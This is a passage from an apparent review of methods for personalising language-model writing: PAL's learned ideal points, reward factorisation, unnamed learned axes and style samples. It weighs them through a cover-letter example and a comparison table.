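A person has to write the items on a checklist or choose the axes of an attribute space. PAL, a system by Chen and colleagues, still uses an ideal point but instead learns the axes from people's choices between pairs of texts.

A language model first converts each text and its prompt into a long list of numbers. A small neural network, $f$, then turns this list into coordinates in a new space. Finding an ideal point for every user from scratch would take too many answers, so PAL builds each one from a few shared prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$, which are like typical users:

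$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} = 1$$

The probability that user $i$ prefers text A to text B is

$$P(A \succ B) = h\big(\lVert f(B) - f(a_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(A) - f(a_i)\rVert^2\big)$$

where $h$ is an increasing function that equals one half when both texts are equally far from the ideal point. Training works as follows:

1. Start with random prototypes, random user weights and a random network.
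2. Take a batch of past choices, and calculate each user's ideal point and its distance to both texts.
3. Adjust the network, the prototypes and the weights so that the chosen texts come out closer. Repeat with new batches.

For a new user, the network and the prototypes stay fixed, and only the weights are learned. Suppose there are two prototypes, which $f$ maps to (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). If $f$ is linear, a user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal point at (0.35, 0.65). One weight is enough to determine any user's ideal point. If a user's answers contain no noise, choosing a draft at (0.3, 0.7) over one at (0.6, 0.6) means their weight on the second prototype is below 0.375. A few more choices would narrow the range of possible weights.

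Chen and colleagues prove that, for a linear network, the number of answers needed from each user grows with the number of prototypes, not the length of the original list, as long as many other users have supplied data. The linear version also amounts to learning a tilted distance, so it could capture an interaction between length and tone, but that interaction would be the same for every user.

A second version of PAL lets the ideal point change with the prompt, so it can represent a user who wants short responses about code and long ones about travel. After ten answers from each new user, it predicted their choices between summaries of Reddit posts with 91.6% accuracy. An earlier method reached about 55%, but it did not adapt to new users.

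The summary test was easy in that its preferences were based on length, with most users preferring longer summaries and the rest shorter ones. PAL had to learn this difference from the users' choices, but a program that counted words could have sorted the users after one or two answers. In the first version of the paper, which used the workers' actual choices, extra prototypes barely helped. Chen and colleagues report 59.3% accuracy on new choices by known users with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

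They blame the data, because the people who collected it gave workers strict instructions and kept only workers whose choices agreed well enough with the researchers' own. This would remove much of the variation in taste that PAL is meant to find. The explanation is plausible, but it also means that PAL's large gains come from data in which researchers had deliberately created the differences in taste.

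### Weights in place of an ideal point

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use no ideal point. They learn a few base functions $\phi_j$ that score every text, and give each user $i$ a weight for each function:

$$r_i(x) = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x)$$

The user is more likely to prefer the text with the higher total. A user with a positive weight on a base function always wants more of it, so this may seem unable to represent someone who wants a medium amount. But for a text at $z$ and an ideal point at $a$, the squared distance expands to

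$$-\lVert z - a\rVert^2 = -\lVert z\rVert^2 + 2\,a\cdot z - \lVert a\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every text, so it can't affect a choice between texts. The middle term is a weighted sum of the text's coordinates, with weights that depend on the user. The first term depends only on the text, so it can serve as one more base function with the same weight for every user. With this function added, reward factorisation can represent any user who has an ideal point.

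To place a new user, the system asks them to choose between the pair of texts for which their choice is most uncertain, updates the weights and repeats. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In a comparison on simulated users, the method scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty, while PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61%. In one place the paper describes these figures as accuracy at predicting choices, and in another as win rates. Chance is 50% in either case.

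This comparison doesn't settle which method suits people better, because language models played the 84 users. Each user was told to like two traits, such as "verbose" and "polite". A weighted sum naturally describes users who simply like a trait, and these users may have no ideal point in the middle of the scale.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their system with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 choices from which the system learned their weights, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised one. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some volunteers almost always preferred it, while others were close to indifferent. The personalised answers were revisions of the ordinary ones, so part of their advantage could come from the revision rather than the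 personalisation. Giving some volunteers answers personalised for somebody else would have tested this.

Both methods predict from a single estimate of each user's position or weights, even when that estimate is based on few answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorisation methods for this. Shenfeld and colleagues track uncertainty when choosing questions, but in the final prediction they use an estimate based on five answers the same way as one based on fifty.

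### Axes without names

Learned axes usually have no names, and the data don't determine which axes are correct. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that mixing the base functions by any invertible matrix and adjusting the user weights to match gives the same predictions, which is the rotation problem from factor analysis.

GPT-4 named the main directions after reading the responses at either end of each one. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match traits used to create the data. That is encouraging, but real choices may depend on mixtures of traits that have no simple name.

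If the axes of a learned space have no names, a user can't ask for a bit less of one, and a tester can't check whether it measures what it should. If a rewrite changes a text's position on that axis, the tester knows that something changed but not whether the user would object. Researchers can test the space as a whole by how well it predicts choices, but that doesn't validate any single axis.

A learned position also describes a person's general taste better than it describes what they want from a particular request. Someone who usually likes detailed answers may want a two-line reply today. PAL can take the prompt into account, but only if it has learned from other people's choices what such a prompt implies.

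### Samples of writing

A user who can't describe a style may be able to provide samples of it. The user wants a new text that resembles the samples in some respects, and the model has to infer which. In Vafa and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants had to reproduce the goal pictures.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether language models can pick up a person's style from a few samples, using more than 400 ordinary writers and over 40,000 outputs per model. Its measures included programs for identifying a text's author, checking whether two texts have the same author, and detecting AI writing. Models came fairly close to the writers' styles in news and e-mail but struggled with blogs and forums, where writing is more informal. This may be partly because news and e-mail leave less room for personal style, so a model can get closer by writing ordinary news or e-mail prose.

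More writing by the same person may help. In the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, trained writers chose models' imitations of famous authors about twice as often when the models had been fine-tuned on the authors' books rather than only given examples in a prompt. But the trained writers judged quality as well as resemblance, and few users have written several books.

Samples of a user's writing preserve combinations of attributes without anyone having to list them. For example, they can show that a user's short notes are warm and their long letters formal. Several samples also show how much the user's style varies, but they don't show which features the user values. A person who writes hurried e-mails with typos probably doesn't want typos in a job application.

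### One cover letter, four representations

Suppose the applicant's letter has 450 words and a formality score of 62, and her ordinary e-mails average 52.

In the benchmark's attribute space, the letter's length is 0.26. "Shorter" without a modifier means a drop of at least 0.2, so the target is at most 164 words, little more than a third of the letter. The default target keeps formality at 0.75, so moving towards her usual style would count as a side effect. A designer could instead base the target on her e-mails, which score 0.40 for formality, but that might be too casual for an employer. Neither target includes her liking for dry jokes or her tendency to start with her conclusion.

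A checklist for the same request might ask:

- Is the letter under 300 words?
- Does it still name the job, her previous employers and her reason for applying?
- Is it free of claims that she didn't make?
- Does it sound like her?

The second and third questions guard against changes to the facts, which none of the other representations does reliably. Answering the first requires a number she never gave. The last repeats her request as a question, and only someone who knows her writing can answer it.

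A learned space would use her past choices between drafts, which show what she likes to read. That may differ from how she writes. If she admires polished prose but writes bluntly, the system could move the letter away from her own voice. It can respond to "shorter" if it takes the prompt into account, but it has no separate check that the letter still mentions her employers.

Three of her old cover letters would record her voice best, including habits she has never noticed. They don't indicate how much to cut, and if each is 600 words long, imitating them closely would make the new letter longer. A model might also copy an old employer's name or a joke that suited a different job.

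A system could combine these methods by writing several drafts, discarding any that break a word limit or fail a factual question, and keeping the one most similar to her old letters. It would then discard a draft that left out an employer, whereas a weighted sum could still favor that draft for having a better joke. The system would still need a good measure of similarity, and none of these studies tested this combination on users.

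| | Attribute point | Checklist | Learned space | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What a designer must measure** | A score for each attribute | A yes or no for each criterion | Many people's choices, and perhaps 10 to 20 from the user | Similarity between a draft and the samples |
| **Do interactions fit?** | Some, with a tilted distance | Yes, if someone writes a joint or conditional criterion | Yes, if the system has learned them from enough choices | Yes, if the samples show them |
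| **Does vagueness fit?** | Only if a range or distribution replaces the point | A range fits, but with sharp limits | Partly, if the system tracks its uncertainty about the user | Partly, because samples vary |
| **Can a tester detect side effects?** | Yes, on the measured attributes | Only those that a criterion covers | A change may show up, but it is hard to name | A draft may become less similar without a clear reason |
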